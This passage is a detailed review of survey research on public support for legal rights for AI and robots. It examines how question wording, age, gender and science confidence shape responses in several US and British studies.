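| AIMS, 2023 | US adults | Legal rights for sentient AI | At most 38% | 38% |
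| Verasight, 2025 | US adults who had used AI for emotional support | Limited or human-like rights for advanced AI | 46% | 57% |
| The Center Square, 2026 | US registered voters | Legal rights or personhood for advanced AI | 11% | 12.5% |

Differences between the samples probably explain some of the gap between Verasight's 46 percent and The Center Square's 11 percent. Age alone cannot explain it, because only 21 percent of voters aged 18 to 29, the age group most favorable to rights in The Center Square's 2026 poll, chose that option.

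The answer options probably matter more. Noble's respondents could not choose limited rights. Owen, who would support a law against cruelty to robots but thinks human rights are for humans, would fit Verasight's middle category. In the 2026 poll, he had to choose between calling AI a tool and making it eligible for "legal rights or personhood", and the second option may have sounded like more than he wanted.

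The tool option also combined two ideas, that humans should control AI and that AI should not have rights. People can accept the first without the second. Farmers control their animals, for example, but the law still forbids cruelty to them. Human control of AI is very popular now, which would have made this option attractive even to people with no firm view on rights. About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In Noble's survey, 45 percent of voters thought there was too little regulation of AI and only 13 percent thought there was too much, according to The Center Square's *Voters Split on Whether There's Enough AI Regulation, New Poll Finds* (2026).

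Mike Noble, who founded the polling company, told The Center Square that AI getting its own rights is "not going to happen anytime soon". He was predicting what will happen, but the poll asked what should happen. The poll is good evidence that few American voters in 2026 liked the idea of legal rights or personhood for advanced AI when they weren't told it could feel. A legislator could fairly cite it in support of a law like Tennessee's. It is much weaker evidence about attitudes toward a machine that can suffer, because Margaret would have chosen the same tool option as everyone who thinks such a machine should have no protection.

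## Which particular rights people would grant

Someone who favors "limited rights" for AI still has to decide which ones. Protective rights shield the holder from harm, such as cruelty or destruction. Political rights let it take part in public life, for instance by voting, holding office or speaking freely. Economic rights let it own things, earn money and make deals. Owen, who would ban cruelty to robots but keep human rights for humans, would grant protective rights but not political or economic ones. Three research teams have asked about rights or legal protections separately, so we can check whether most people think like Owen. All three collected their data before ChatGPT was released.

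### Eleven rights, one of them accepted

Lima and colleagues showed 1,270 US users of Amazon Mechanical Turk eleven statements in random order, one for each right. Some participants read about robots and others about AI programs, but the two groups' answers did not differ significantly overall. Participants answered on a five-point scale, scored from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree"). Later in the session, participants read a short text about legal personhood and rated the rights again.

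| Right | Kind | Average before the text | Average after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | Protective | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | Political | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | Economic | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | Protective | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | Economic | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | Economic | −0.80 | −0.51 |
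| Nationality | Political | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | Enforces other rights | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | Economic | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| Life | Protective | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | Economic | −0.98 | −0.66 |

The study itself does not sort the rights into kinds. Lima and colleagues print the first contracts figure without its minus sign, evidently by mistake, since they describe participants as mostly opposed.

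Protection from cruelty was the only right that participants supported on average, and only slightly. Its average was 0.17, which would mean that agreement led disagreement by 17 percentage points if nobody had chosen a "strongly" answer. The least supported rights were life and holding assets, whose averages were close to "somewhat disagree" and too close to each other to rank. Younger participants and liberals were less opposed to the rights than other participants.

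Participants saw each right stated without the arguments for it. Lima and colleagues included the right to hold assets because a robot with its own money could pay damages, much as a company pays a fine. But a participant who read that robots can possess assets probably pictured a rich robot rather than one compensating someone it had injured. Lima and colleagues included nationality because Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia in 2017.

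The wording also mattered a great deal. For each right, the researchers wrote an indirect statement ("No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs"), a direct one ("Robots should receive payment for their work") and an explicit one that used the word "right". Each participant saw one of the three at random. For contracts, the indirect version, "Valid contracts can have robots as parties", scored at least 0.46 standard deviations (about 0.6 points) higher than the other two, which is a larger gap than the one between contracts and freedom of speech in the table. This statement also reads like a claim about what the law allows, so some participants may have agreed with it as a matter of fact.

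Even support for protection from cruelty depends on the wording. The explicit version, "Robots should have the right against cruel punishment or treatment", scored at least 0.39 standard deviations, or about half a point, below each of the others. If roughly a third of participants saw each version, its average must have been about −0.2 or lower. So participants agreed that people shouldn't be cruel to robots, but on average they slightly opposed giving robots a right against cruelty. Lima and colleagues interpret the result similarly. Part of the drop may be because "the right against cruel treatment" is awkward English.

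For the right to life, the indirect wording lowered support instead of raising it. "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" makes explicit that humans would lose the ability to turn robots off, which a general right to life does not mention.

### How far short texts moved opinion

Lima and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of four texts to read between the two rounds of ratings. Each text consisted of six to nine illustrated cards and corrected what the researchers considered a misunderstanding about legal personhood. Participants spent an average of 98 seconds on the cards and had to answer a question about the content correctly before they could continue.

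| What the text explained | Readers | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, a river and other non-humans already have legal rights | 306 | 0.44 |
| Legal personhood is not reserved for humans | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about what legal personhood requires | 286 | 0.14 |
| Women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other people | 382 | 0.13 |

The effect size is the change in the average rating divided by the standard deviation, and the researchers treated 0.3 as the threshold for a moderate effect. The examples of non-human rights holders raised ratings by 0.41 points on the scale, and the examples of disadvantaged humans raised them by 0.13 points.

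The non-human examples raised support most for the rights to sue (0.60 points), enter contracts (0.58) and hold assets (0.55). The cards had described companies suing and making contracts, so readers may simply have applied those examples to machines. Average opinion did not shift from opposition to support for any right. Copyright came closest, at −0.03 among people who had read the non-human examples. About 17 percent of the participants who opposed the rights overall in the first round supported them overall in the second.

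None of the texts significantly changed ratings of protection from cruelty. This may be because they had little to do with cruelty: learning that a company can sign contracts doesn't give people a reason to think they should be kind to a robot. Lima and colleagues suggest instead that support was already positive and so had little room to improve, but this is less likely because the rating of 0.17 was well below the maximum of 2.

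It is hard to tell how much of the change was a real change of mind. No group read an unrelated text, so the study didn't measure how much ratings would have risen just from answering twice. Participants also rated robot rights, read a text favorable to them, and then rated the same rights again, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. Lima and colleagues consider this problem small, partly because ratings rose consistently across the rights, but people trying to give the expected answer would produce the same pattern.

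The difference between the texts is better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to read one or the other. The non-human examples moved ratings by 0.28 points more than the human ones, even though both groups answered twice and both texts leaned the same way. Telling people that companies and rivers have rights therefore probably made them somewhat less opposed to rights for machines, at least briefly. The average participant finished the whole survey in under seven minutes, and the researchers did not test whether the effect lasted or whether a text with arguments against robot rights would have reversed it.

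### Updates and energy, but not votes and property

De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, used a longer list of 20 rights, most of them adapted to machines from United Nations human rights agreements. The right to food became access to energy, the right to health became updates and maintenance, and the right to education became the development of new capabilities. They derived the right to copy oneself and the right "not to be terminated indefinitely" from a draft declaration on animal rights. They added "indefinitely" because a switched-off robot can be switched on again.

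The 439 participants rated each right on a seven-point scale from opposition to support. Of these, 200 were Americans from an April 2020 pilot, which de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2021) had published under the same title. Another 97 people from Europe and 142 from Asia answered in May 2021. All took part through online platforms, and the Europeans and Asians had to pass an English test.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items that people tend to rate high or low together. Each item gets a "loading" on each group, or factor, and a loading near 1 means the item follows that factor closely.

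The first factor, which they called sociopolitical rights, contained thirteen items:

- voting and being elected
- owning property, earning fair wages and entering into contracts
- making its own decisions and forming its own biography
- freedom of expression and the freedom to leave and return to any country
- pursuing robot interests collectively
- choosing which services to provide
- copying itself
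- not being terminated

The second factor contained six rights: updates and maintenance, energy, not being abused, developing new capabilities, a fair trial, and storing and processing data. In the pilot, the researchers called these "computing rights", a clearer name than the later paper's "robot rights". They left out the pursuit of happiness because it belonged about equally to both factors.

De Graaf and colleagues used factor analysis to find which rights people see as related, then averaged the ratings within each factor to see which ones people favored. They also used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, and found three groups.

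| Participants | Number | Computing rights | Sociopolitical rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favorable group | 99 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Middle group | 245 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Least favorable group | 93 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Everyone | 439 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so participants on average supported computing rights and mildly opposed sociopolitical ones. The difference also appeared among non-Americans. The pilot averages were 5.1 for computing rights and 3.4 for sociopolitical rights, which implies that the 239 Europeans and Asians averaged roughly 4.9 and 3.5.

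Only the middle group, slightly more than half of the sample, supported computing rights and opposed sociopolitical ones on average. The most favorable group supported both, and the least favorable group opposed both. The factor analysis suggests that people differ mainly in how they feel about robot rights in general. The first factor accounted for 55 percent of the variation in ratings and the second for only 9 percent, so someone who supported one right more than most people usually supported the others more too. Katz and Mays (2024) developed a questionnaire on robots' rights and responsibilities and found a single factor for rights, along with one for responsibilities and one for capabilities. Whether rights split into two groups seems to depend on which items a study includes.

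*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022) states in its discussion section that about 80 percent of people agree that robots should have updates, energy and data processing and should not be abused. That figure matches the combined size of the two groups whose average for computing rights was above the midpoint (344 of 437, or 79 percent). A person in those groups could still have opposed one of the rights, so the figure should not be read as the share who supported each one. The published averages cover each factor as a whole and therefore cannot show how popular any single right was.

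Support for computing rights may have little to do with rights. An office manager can think that a printer should have electricity and the latest software without believing that it has a right to them. The researchers recognize that participants may have read these items as operating requirements. They also suggest that people may have understood abuse of a robot as damage to someone else's property, which would explain why that item was grouped with energy and updates.

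Participants also judged 21 possible reasons for granting robots rights. For each one, they were asked to suppose that robots had some feature, such as sight and hearing, and to judge how convincing a reason that would be. A second factor analysis divided the reasons into two groups. De Graaf and colleagues called one "compassion", since it included feelings, pain, pleasure, love and a conscience. The other, "cognition", included language, memory, learning, attention and superintelligence, along with less obviously mental features such as moving around and looking human.

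On average, participants rated compassion reasons 4.6 out of 7 and cognition reasons 3.7. All three groups of participants found compassion reasons more convincing, which fits the AIMS finding that support for moral consideration is mostly higher when a statement specifies that the AI is sentient. But the compassion reasons include two that have little to do with compassion: that robots act on their own, and that humans can no longer be held responsible for what robots do. Among the 93 least favorable participants, compassion reasons averaged only 2.5. Either these people would refuse rights even to a robot that felt pain, or they couldn't take the premise seriously.

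### Sentient AI beside animals, nature and future people

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked US adults the same questions about sentient AI and eight other groups. The comparison helps show whether people are strict about machines in particular or about legal protection generally. The table shows how much legal protection participants thought each group has and should have, from 0 to 100. It also shows how many thought the group includes at least some "persons", and how many thought it should have standing, the right to bring a lawsuit, in at least some cases.

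| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Gap | Some are persons | Should have standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | +32 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | +44 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | +32 | 48% | 48% |
| People born in the next 100 years | 34 | 70 | +36 | 64% | 44% |
| People outside the country | 39 | 68 | +29 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | +18 | 75% | 82% |
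| People more than 100 years from now | 25 | 63 | +38 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | +26 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | −32 | 54% | 67% |

Participants wanted less protection for sentient AI than for any other group except corporations, and AI came last on both personhood and standing. They had been told to assume that the AI could feel pleasure and pain, but they still wanted 23 points less protection for it than for animals. For most people, then, the capacity to suffer is not enough by itself to justify the protection they want for animals. Some may also have doubted the premise, since they had to imagine AI feeling pain but already knew that animals such as dogs do.

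An average of 50 could mean that most people want moderate protection, or that some want a great deal and others want none. Respondents who have no idea how to answer are also likely to choose 50.

Martínez and Winter suggest that people may see AI as more neglected than other neglected groups, because the ratio of wanted to current protection was significantly higher for AI than for seven of the eight other groups. But the difference between wanted and current protection supports the opposite conclusion. It was 26 points for sentient AI, compared with 32 for animals, 36 and 38 for the two groups of future people, and 44 for the environment.

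The points are a better guide here than the ratios. A ratio becomes very large when the starting value is close to zero, so a participant who rated current protection at 1 and wanted 10 would count as wanting a tenfold increase. Dividing the average rating for desired protection by the average for current protection gives 2.1 for both sentient AI and the environment, and 2.5 for people in the distant future. The researchers' result therefore probably depends heavily on participants who thought AI has almost no protection today. It is also unclear what participants were rating, since sentient AI may not exist for the law to protect or neglect.

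Most participants opposed or were undecided about legal personhood and legal standing for sentient AI, though on average they wanted it to have more protection. Martínez and Winter infer that the extra protection would have to come from another mechanism, which they leave to future research. Animal cruelty laws, which prosecutors enforce, are one model.

### Do people accept protection and refuse power?

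Several of these results suggest that many people think like Owen. Lima's participants supported only one right, protection from cruelty. In the study by de Graaf and colleagues, not being abused belonged to the group of rights with the higher average, while voting, holding office and owning property were the three items most closely tied to the lower-average group.

The right to life is the clearest exception to Owen's view. Being destroyed is about the worst harm that could happen to a machine with interests, yet Lima and colleagues found that participants opposed the right to life as strongly as the right to hold assets. They also opposed privacy, another protective right. The three protective rights average −0.46 and the five economic rights −0.76, but protection from cruelty accounts for the whole gap. Without it, the other two protective rights average −0.77. After protection from cruelty,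 the least unpopular rights were freedom of speech, which is political, and copyright, which is economic.

The groups of rights that de Graaf and colleagues found also mix protections with powers. The right not to be terminated was in the same group as the rights to vote and own property. The right to develop new capabilities was in the same group as the right not to be abused, although a robot that keeps gaining abilities becomes more powerful. The right to a fair trial protects the accused, but it would make little sense for a machine that nobody could hold responsible.

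In the comparison by Martínez and Winter, support for protecting a group often differs from support for giving it legal powers. Participants wanted the least protection for corporations, but two-thirds would let them sue. They wanted much more protection for people in the distant future, but only 41 percent would grant them standing, perhaps because people who are not yet born cannot hire a lawyer. Sentient AI ranked near the bottom on both measures, so its rankings do not show this difference. The absolute levels cannot show whether people would rather protect AI than give it legal powers, because an average rating of 50 out of 100 and a 35 percent share in favor are on different scales.

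The burden on humans may explain the answers better. An owner gives up nothing by not kicking a robot, and would charge and update it anyway. But people could not switch off a robot with a right to life, even if it malfunctioned, and a robot with a right to privacy could refuse to show what it had done with its users' data. Lima and colleagues suggest that people oppose robot wages partly because paying a robot would mean spending more money on a machine that someone has already bought.

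But this explanation is easy to fit to known results, and it also has exceptions. Participants strongly opposed letting robots enter contracts, for example, although this need not burden anyone much. A fairer test would ask one group of people how much each right would restrict humans, ask a second group which rights they support, and then check whether the first group's answers predict the second group's.

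Sentience could also change which rights people accept. In the first two studies, the statements about single rights did not describe the machine as sentient. Martínez and Winter specified sentience but did not ask about cruelty, destruction or pay. Someone who sees no reason to keep an unfeeling robot switched on might answer differently about one that is afraid of being switched off.

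## How answers differ by age and gender

In the British survey, 17 percent of people agreed that we will one day have to extend human rights to robots. The figure was 21 percent among men, 13 percent among women, and 27 percent among people under 30. Age and gender help predict who will agree, but they are a poor guide to any one person's answer because most people of any age or gender did not agree.

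### The British gender gap

Agreement was 21% among men and 13% among women. With 5,153 respondents, about half of them women, this 8-point gap has a standard margin of error of about 2 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Men's odds of agreeing were about 1.8 times women's, with a margin of error from roughly 1.5 to 2.1.

Waite and Spencer rejected the explanation that men agree more often only because they are readier to give an opinion. They found that 11 percent of men and 15 percent of women answered "don't know", a difference too small to matter much. Without those answers, 24 percent of men and 15 percent of women agreed, and the gap is still about 8 points. Even if the extra 4 percent of women who didn't know had all agreed, agreement among women would have reached only 17 percent.

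Age can explain very little of the gender gap. Women live longer, and older people agree less often. But even if under-30s made up 24 percent of the men and only 20 percent of the women, a bigger difference than one would expect in Britain, the resulting gender gap would be about half a point.

### The age gap in Britain and elsewhere

The age gap is larger than the gender gap. If 27 percent of the 1,133 respondents under 30 agreed, and 17 percent of the whole sample did, then about 14 percent of those aged 30 and over must have agreed. The difference is 13 points, give or take 3. Agreement was also noticeably higher among people in their thirties than among older people, so it must be below 14 percent among those over 40.

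Waite and Spencer report results by age and by gender, but not by both together. If the odds ratio between men and women were the same at every age, about 33 percent of men under 30 would agree, compared with 21 percent of women under 30, 18 percent of older men and 11 percent of older women. But the gender gap could also be concentrated among the young or among the old without changing the reported figures.

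Younger people were also more favorable in three American sources, which asked what should happen and not what will:

- On the five-point scale that Lima and colleagues used, participants over 34 rated the eleven rights at least 0.28 points lower than younger ones did. The average rating was about −0.65, so the younger participants were probably opposed too, only less strongly. After everyone had read a text about legal personhood, the age difference was at least 0.33 points, so the texts did not bring older participants any closer to younger ones.
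- In The Center Square's poll of June 2026, 21 percent of voters aged 18 to 29 chose the option of legal rights or personhood, compared with 11 percent overall.
- The 2024 wave of AIMS points the same way, although only indirectly.

The AIMS result comes from a study of survey methods, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). It compared 1,099 US adults recruited by the research company Ipsos with 1,510 from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The Prolific sample showed less moral concern for AI and was slightly younger, with 32 percent aged 18 to 34, compared with 28 percent of the Ipsos sample.

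The researchers estimated how much each characteristic contributed to the difference between the samples. The Prolific sample showed less moral concern than the Ipsos sample, but based on age alone it should have shown more. Younger respondents must therefore have shown more concern than older ones who were similar in the other respects the model covered, such as income, politics and exposure to AI. The same was true for concern about how people treat sentient AI and for support for policies on its behalf. Because the two samples were so close in age, these results indicate the direction of the difference between younger and older respondents but provide little evidence of its size.

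De Graaf and colleagues found a weaker pattern in their three groups of participants. People aged 55 and over were more likely than others to be in the group that opposed both kinds of rights (the age difference between the groups was significant, *p* = 0.029). People aged 30 and under were somewhat more common in the middle group, but that could easily be chance. De Graaf and colleagues list age in their discussion as an exception to the general lack of strong relations, but they conclude that there was no strong relation with age.

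Both statements are defensible, since a relation can be significant without being strong, but the study is a poor test of age. The average participant was 35, and few were over 55. The researchers also recruited older people mostly in the United States and younger people mostly in Asia. Americans were more likely than others to be in the most favorable group, which should have made older participants look more favorable to robot rights. The age difference might therefore have been larger within a single continent.

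### Where the gender gap disappears

Studies agree much less on gender. De Graaf and colleagues found no gender difference: their three groups contained nearly the same mix of men and women (*p* = 0.941). The test result implies that the share of men who fell into any one group, such as "most favorable", was within 2 points of the share of women. But with only about 230 men and 200 women, the margin of error on such a difference is around 8 points or more, so the study could just about have missed a gap as large as the British one.

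In the study by Lima and colleagues, women moved slightly more toward robot rights than men did after reading the texts. The difference was only 0.08 points on the five-point scale, a fifth of the average effect of the most persuasive text, but it shows that women were at least as open as men to arguments for legal personhood. The researchers mention differences by age and politics in the ratings participants gave before reading a text, but they don't mention gender, so it is unclear whether men and women started with similar views.

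AIMS finds that gender predicts a broad set of attitudes toward AI. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues described age and gender as "consistent predictors" of moral consideration for AI, after adjusting for characteristics such as education, income and religion. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey Supplement 2023* likewise lists them among the most consistent predictors, because each was significantly associated with at least five of eight combined scores. Calling gender a consistent predictor does not specify whether men or women are more favorable toward AI.

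Besides moral concern, the eight scores in the supplement include perceived risk, support for bans, trust, and positive emotions such as awe. Only two of them, concern about how people treat AI and concern about the possible suffering of large language models, are directly about an AI's interests. Gender could predict five or even six of the eight without predicting either of these.

There is no good evidence that the gender gap is specific to legal rights, or that it extends to moral concern in general. The AIMS scores don't show whether men and women differ more on one than the other, because they average the statement on legal rights for sentient AI with eight others, including statements on welfare standards, medical experiments and joining a demonstration. A woman who strongly favors welfare standards but opposes legal rights could get the same score as a man with the opposite views.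 The British item doesn't allow the comparison either, because it covers only human rights and respondents answered with a forecast.

How AIMS treats "no opinion" answers could also distort its gender results. Pauketat and colleagues left these answers out of the published percentages, but in their models they scored them as 4, the middle of a seven-point scale. In 2021, 18 percent of answers to the statements supporting sentient AI, including the one on legal rights, were "no opinion". If American women choose "no opinion" more often than men, as British women did with "don't know", the scoring would pull women's average toward the middle and, on an unpopular statement such as legal rights, make women look more favorable than they do in the percentages.

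In the 2024 AIMS figures, gender accounted for almost none of the difference between the Ipsos and Prolific samples, but only because both were about half women. This would have been true even if every woman had disagreed with every man, so it doesn't show whether men and women answered differently.

### Is the gap about rights or about technology?

Respondents to the British survey also answered questions about other kinds of AI and robots, and men were more favorable than women to all of them. In the table, the figures for people aged 30 and over are estimated from the totals and the number of people under 30. An odds ratio above 1 means that men, or people under 30, were more favorable to the technology.

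| Statement | Men | Women | Odds ratio, gender | Under 30 | 30 and over | Odds ratio, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We will one day have to extend human rights to robots | 21% | 13% | 1.8 | 27% | 14% | 2.2 |
| I would consider getting an AI companion | 28% | 13% | 2.6 | 29% | 17% | 1.9 |
| I would be reluctant to get in a self-driving car | 47% | 64% | 2.0 | 45% | 59% | 1.8 |

The gender gap is smaller for giving robots human rights than for robot companions or self-driving cars. Some respondents may have taken "companion" to mean a romantic partner or a sex robot, which might appeal more to men, but that can't explain the gap on self-driving cars. Men were also more inclined to prefer a robot surgeon. Waite and Spencer's test results imply a gap in average answers of nearly 0.4 standard deviations, about the same as for cars.

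The gap between men and women is no larger for robot rights than for cars, so women probably don't object to robot rights in particular. A simpler explanation is that men are more comfortable with new machines in general, and that this affects their answers on rights too.

But similar gaps can have different causes. Men were 15 points more open to a companion than women. For that difference to produce the whole 8-point gap on rights, about 60 percent of people open to a companion would have to agree with the human rights item, compared with 6 percent of everyone else. If the figures were 35 and 12.5 percent, still a strong association, openness to a companion would explain only about 3 points of the gap. A better measure of comfort with technology, combining several questions, might explain more.

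Researchers could test this without a new survey, because the same 5,153 people answered all of the questions. They would fit one model that predicts people's answers on human rights from gender alone, then a second that adds their answers on companions, cars and surgeons. If the odds ratio for gender fell from 1.8 to nearly 1, attitudes toward technology would explain most of the gender gap. If it fell only to about 1.6, something else would explain most of it.

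The technology explanation fits age less well. Age made no difference to whether people would prefer a robot surgeon, so young people are not keener on every kind of machine. Rights are also the only item in the table with a larger ratio for age (2.2) than for gender (1.8). The difference is not large, but it suggests that young people's greater comfort with machines is at most part of the reason they expect robots to have rights.

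### Other explanations for the gender gap

Men and women may understand the human rights item differently. Someone who expects robots to become extremely advanced has a reason to agree with it, whether or not they like the idea. If more men than women expect this, men will agree more often even if equal numbers of men and women want robots to have rights. The additional men who agree could mostly be people like Colin in the earlier example, who expects robot rights and dreads them.

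The results from de Graaf and colleagues are consistent with this. They found no gender gap in responses to statements beginning "Robots should have the right to", which concern values. But their participants also differed from the British ones. All had signed up to online work or research platforms, and almost a quarter worked in computing or engineering. The women in that sample may have been about as comfortable with technology as the men, which would remove a gap that depends on such comfort. The study therefore fits either explanation, though it may be too small to support either.

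An experiment could separate what people expect from what they support by asking a random half of a large sample whether robots will one day have human rights and the other half whether they should. With 5,000 people, the margin of error for the difference between the two gender gaps would be about 4 points. If men were 8 points more likely than women to say robots will have rights, but equally likely to say they should, the British gap would mostly reflect different expectations about the future.

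Science education and science confidence may also help explain the gender gap, since people with more of either agree with the human rights item more often. If men have more science education on average, or are more confident about what they know, adjusting for these differences would narrow the gap.

### Familiarity, life stage and generation

Waite and Spencer wrote that the age result is what one would expect, because younger people are more familiar with AI and more at ease with it. The American data raise doubts about both of these reasons.

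In the 2021 AIMS data, people who owned AI devices did not differ significantly from non-owners in their moral consideration of AI. This is some evidence against the idea that using AI makes people more sympathetic to it, but owning a device such as a robot vacuum cleaner may not have the same effect as having long conversations with an AI. A better test would give a random group of older people a chatbot for a few months and compare their views on rights with those of a similar group who didn't get one.

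Being at ease with AI doesn't obviously explain younger people's greater moral concern either. In the 2024 AIMS comparison, perceived threat followed the same age pattern as moral concern, which implies that younger people found AI more threatening than otherwise similar older people did. The evidence is indirect, and the effect may be small. But the two attitudes are compatible, since someone who thinks AI is powerful and possibly conscious has reason both to fear it and to care how people treat it.

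Older and younger people might also imagine different things when they read the word "robot", but differences in imagined appearance may not matter much. When De Graaf and colleagues asked participants to pick the picture closest to their idea of a robot, 61 percent picked one of the two most humanlike. The choice was weakly associated with one of the study's other scales, on how well robots can interact with the world, and with none of the rest. Careless answers by young panel members could also make their agreement look higher than it is.

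It is unclear whether young people will keep their views as they age. A life-stage explanation predicts that today's young adults will become more skeptical, because people are more open to unusual ideas at 25 than at 60. A generational explanation predicts that people who grew up with smartphones and talking machines will keep their attitudes into old age. The 2021 survey cannot distinguish between the two, because everyone under 30 at the time was both young and born after 1990.

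Repeating the question in 2031, when the youngest British group will be about 26 to 39 years old, would help show whether the age gap is generational or a matter of life stage. If it is generational, that group should still agree much more often than people over 40. If it is a matter of life stage, their lead should have shrunk, and people who are under 30 by then should be the most favorable. Asking the same individuals again would be best, because then a change could not come from recruiting a different kind of panel member.

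A person's age is the survey year minus their birth year, so no model can separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year without a further assumption. For example, if a convincing humanoid robot went on sale in 2029 and mainly impressed people in their thirties, the result would look like a difference between generations. The AIMS survey repeated the same questions in 2021, 2023 and 2024, but three years is too short a time to see the effects of growing older.

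Young adults were still the most favorable group in the 2026 American poll, five years after the British survey, but the poll doesn't show why. Young people may always be more open to rights for machines, or this particular generation may be. The result fits both explanations, since everyone who was 18 to 29 in 2026 had also been under 30 in 2021. The comparison is also limited because the American poll was in a different country and asked what should happen.

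## Science education and confidence in one's own scientific knowledge

In the British survey, agreement with the human rights item rose with science education and with people's confidence in their own knowledge of science. Waite and Spencer report both results without a regression, so neither is adjusted for age, gender or anything else that might differ between the groups.

### Agreement by science qualification

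The questionnaire asked for people's highest qualification in science, including engineering, medicine and mathematics. British pupils usually take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18.

| Highest science qualification | Respondents | Agree with the human rights item | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,006 | 11% | 2 points |
| GCSE | 2,086 | 17% | 2 points |
| A level | 842 | 21% | 3 points |
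| Undergraduate degree or technical qualification | 715 | 19% | 3 points |
| Master's degree | 233 | 26% | 6 points |
| PhD | 78 | 25% | 10 points |

Overall, agreement rose with the level of science qualification. Compared with people who had no science qualification, people with a GCSE agreed 6 percentage points more often (give or take 2.5), and the 311 people with a master's degree or PhD agreed 15 points more often (give or take about 5).

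The order of the highest education levels is unclear. Only 78 people had PhDs, so the true share of PhDs who agree could be anywhere from about 15 to 35 percent. They might agree less often than people with A levels or more often than people with master's degrees. The dip after A levels could also be due to chance, or to the next category combining physics graduates with people who have technical qualifications, some of whom may have studied little science since school.

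Even among people with a master's degree or PhD in science, about three in four did not agree. This group is small and made up only about 9 percent of the people who agreed. More than half of those who agreed had no science qualification above a GCSE.

### Agreement by science confidence

Agreement was 25 percent among the 1,794 people with high confidence in their scientific knowledge, 17 percent among the 1,739 with medium confidence and 10 percent among the 1,620 with low confidence. The gap between the high and low groups is 15 percentage points, plus or minus 2.5, and the odds ratio is 3.

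That odds ratio looks much larger than those for age (2.2) and gender (1.8), but it leaves out the middle third of the sample, while the other two compare one group with everyone else. Comparing the high-confidence group with everyone else gives 25 percent agreement versus about 14 percent, and an odds ratio of 2.1. Science confidence therefore predicts agreement about as well as being under 30 does.

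A greater tendency to choose "don't know" could explain only part of the lower agreement among people who doubt their knowledge of science. About 13 percent of the sample, or 670 people, chose "don't know". Even if all of them had low science confidence, agreement among the rest of that group would still be only 17 percent, well below 25 percent.

### How the survey measured confidence and knowledge

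In Theos' questionnaire, respondents rated how confident they were that they understood the basics of nine areas: evolution, the Big Bang, medical science, chemistry, climate change, psychology, neuroscience, ecology and geology. The options ran from "very confident" to "not at all confident". Waite and Spencer do not explain in their paper on robot rights how they formed the three confidence groups, but they probably used these ratings. The groups are nearly equal in size, so "high" seems to mean more confident than about two-thirds of the sample, and not necessarily "very confident".

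The nine areas do not include computing or engineering, so a geologist could easily reach the top group without knowing how a chatbot works. Psychology and neuroscience are the areas most relevant to whether a machine could have a mind.

The survey also included a quiz of nine statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms" and "Lasers work by focusing sound waves", taken from a series of surveys that the polling company Ipsos MORI had run for the British government. Respondents could answer "definitely true", "probably true", "probably false", "definitely false" or "don't know". In their paper on robot surgeons and companions, Waite and Spencer scored the answers for both correctness and confidence, then divided respondents into the top, middle and bottom thirds for science knowledge.

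The quiz therefore doesn't separate knowledge from confidence. Waite and Spencer don't say how many points each answer earned, but suppose a "definitely" answer earns 2 points if right and loses 2 if wrong, a "probably" answer earns or loses 1, and "don't know" scores 0. A cautious person who gets all nine statements right but always answers "probably" scores 9. A bolder person who always answers "definitely" and gets seven right and two wrong scores 10, and so ranks as more knowledgeable despite knowing less.

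Waite and Spencer note that people with high knowledge are not necessarily those with high confidence. They report only confidence for the human rights item, but both knowledge and confidence for the statement about preferring a robot surgeon. They also wrote a second quiz, about religion, with statements such as "Buddha means 'enlightened one'".

| Would prefer a robot surgeon | Top group | Middle group | Bottom group |
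|---|---|---|---|
| By science confidence | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| By science knowledge | 9% | 5% | 6% |
| By religion knowledge | 8% | 7% | 6% |

Confidence in one's own scientific knowledge was a much better predictor than the knowledge itself. The gap between the most and least confident people was 9 points, compared with 3 points between the most and least knowledgeable. This difference is more notable because confidence also raises people's knowledge scores. Knowledge of religion predicted a preference for robot surgeons almost as well as knowledge of science did, which is hard to explain if understanding science makes people comfortable with these machines.

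The surgeon result may not hold for robot rights. It could be peculiar to that statement, since science knowledge mattered more than religion knowledge for AI companions and self-driving cars. But it is a good reason not to describe people with high science confidence as "scientifically informed". The British finding is that people who think they understand science are more likely to expect rights for robots.

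The answers about self-driving cars count against another possible explanation, that confident people are readier to agree with any statement put to them. Confident people agreed less often than others that they would be reluctant to get in a self-driving car. A general habit of agreeing would have made them agree more often.

### What gender, age and qualifications could explain

Men agreed with the human rights item more often than women, so the confidence gap might partly be a gender gap. Waite and Spencer don't report how many men were in each confidence group. Suppose that men made up 65 percent of the high-confidence group and 35 percent of the low-confidence group, and that confidence itself made no difference. Using the agreement rates of 21 percent for men and 13 percent for women:

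- Expected agreement in the high-confidence group would be 0.65 × 21 + 0.35 × 13 = 18.2 percent.
- Expected agreement in the low-confidence group would be 0.35 × 21 + 0.65 × 13 = 15.8 percent.

Gender alone would then produce 2.4 of the 15 points. Even if the high-confidence group were all men and the low-confidence group all women, the gap would be only 8 points, so gender can explain at most part of the result.

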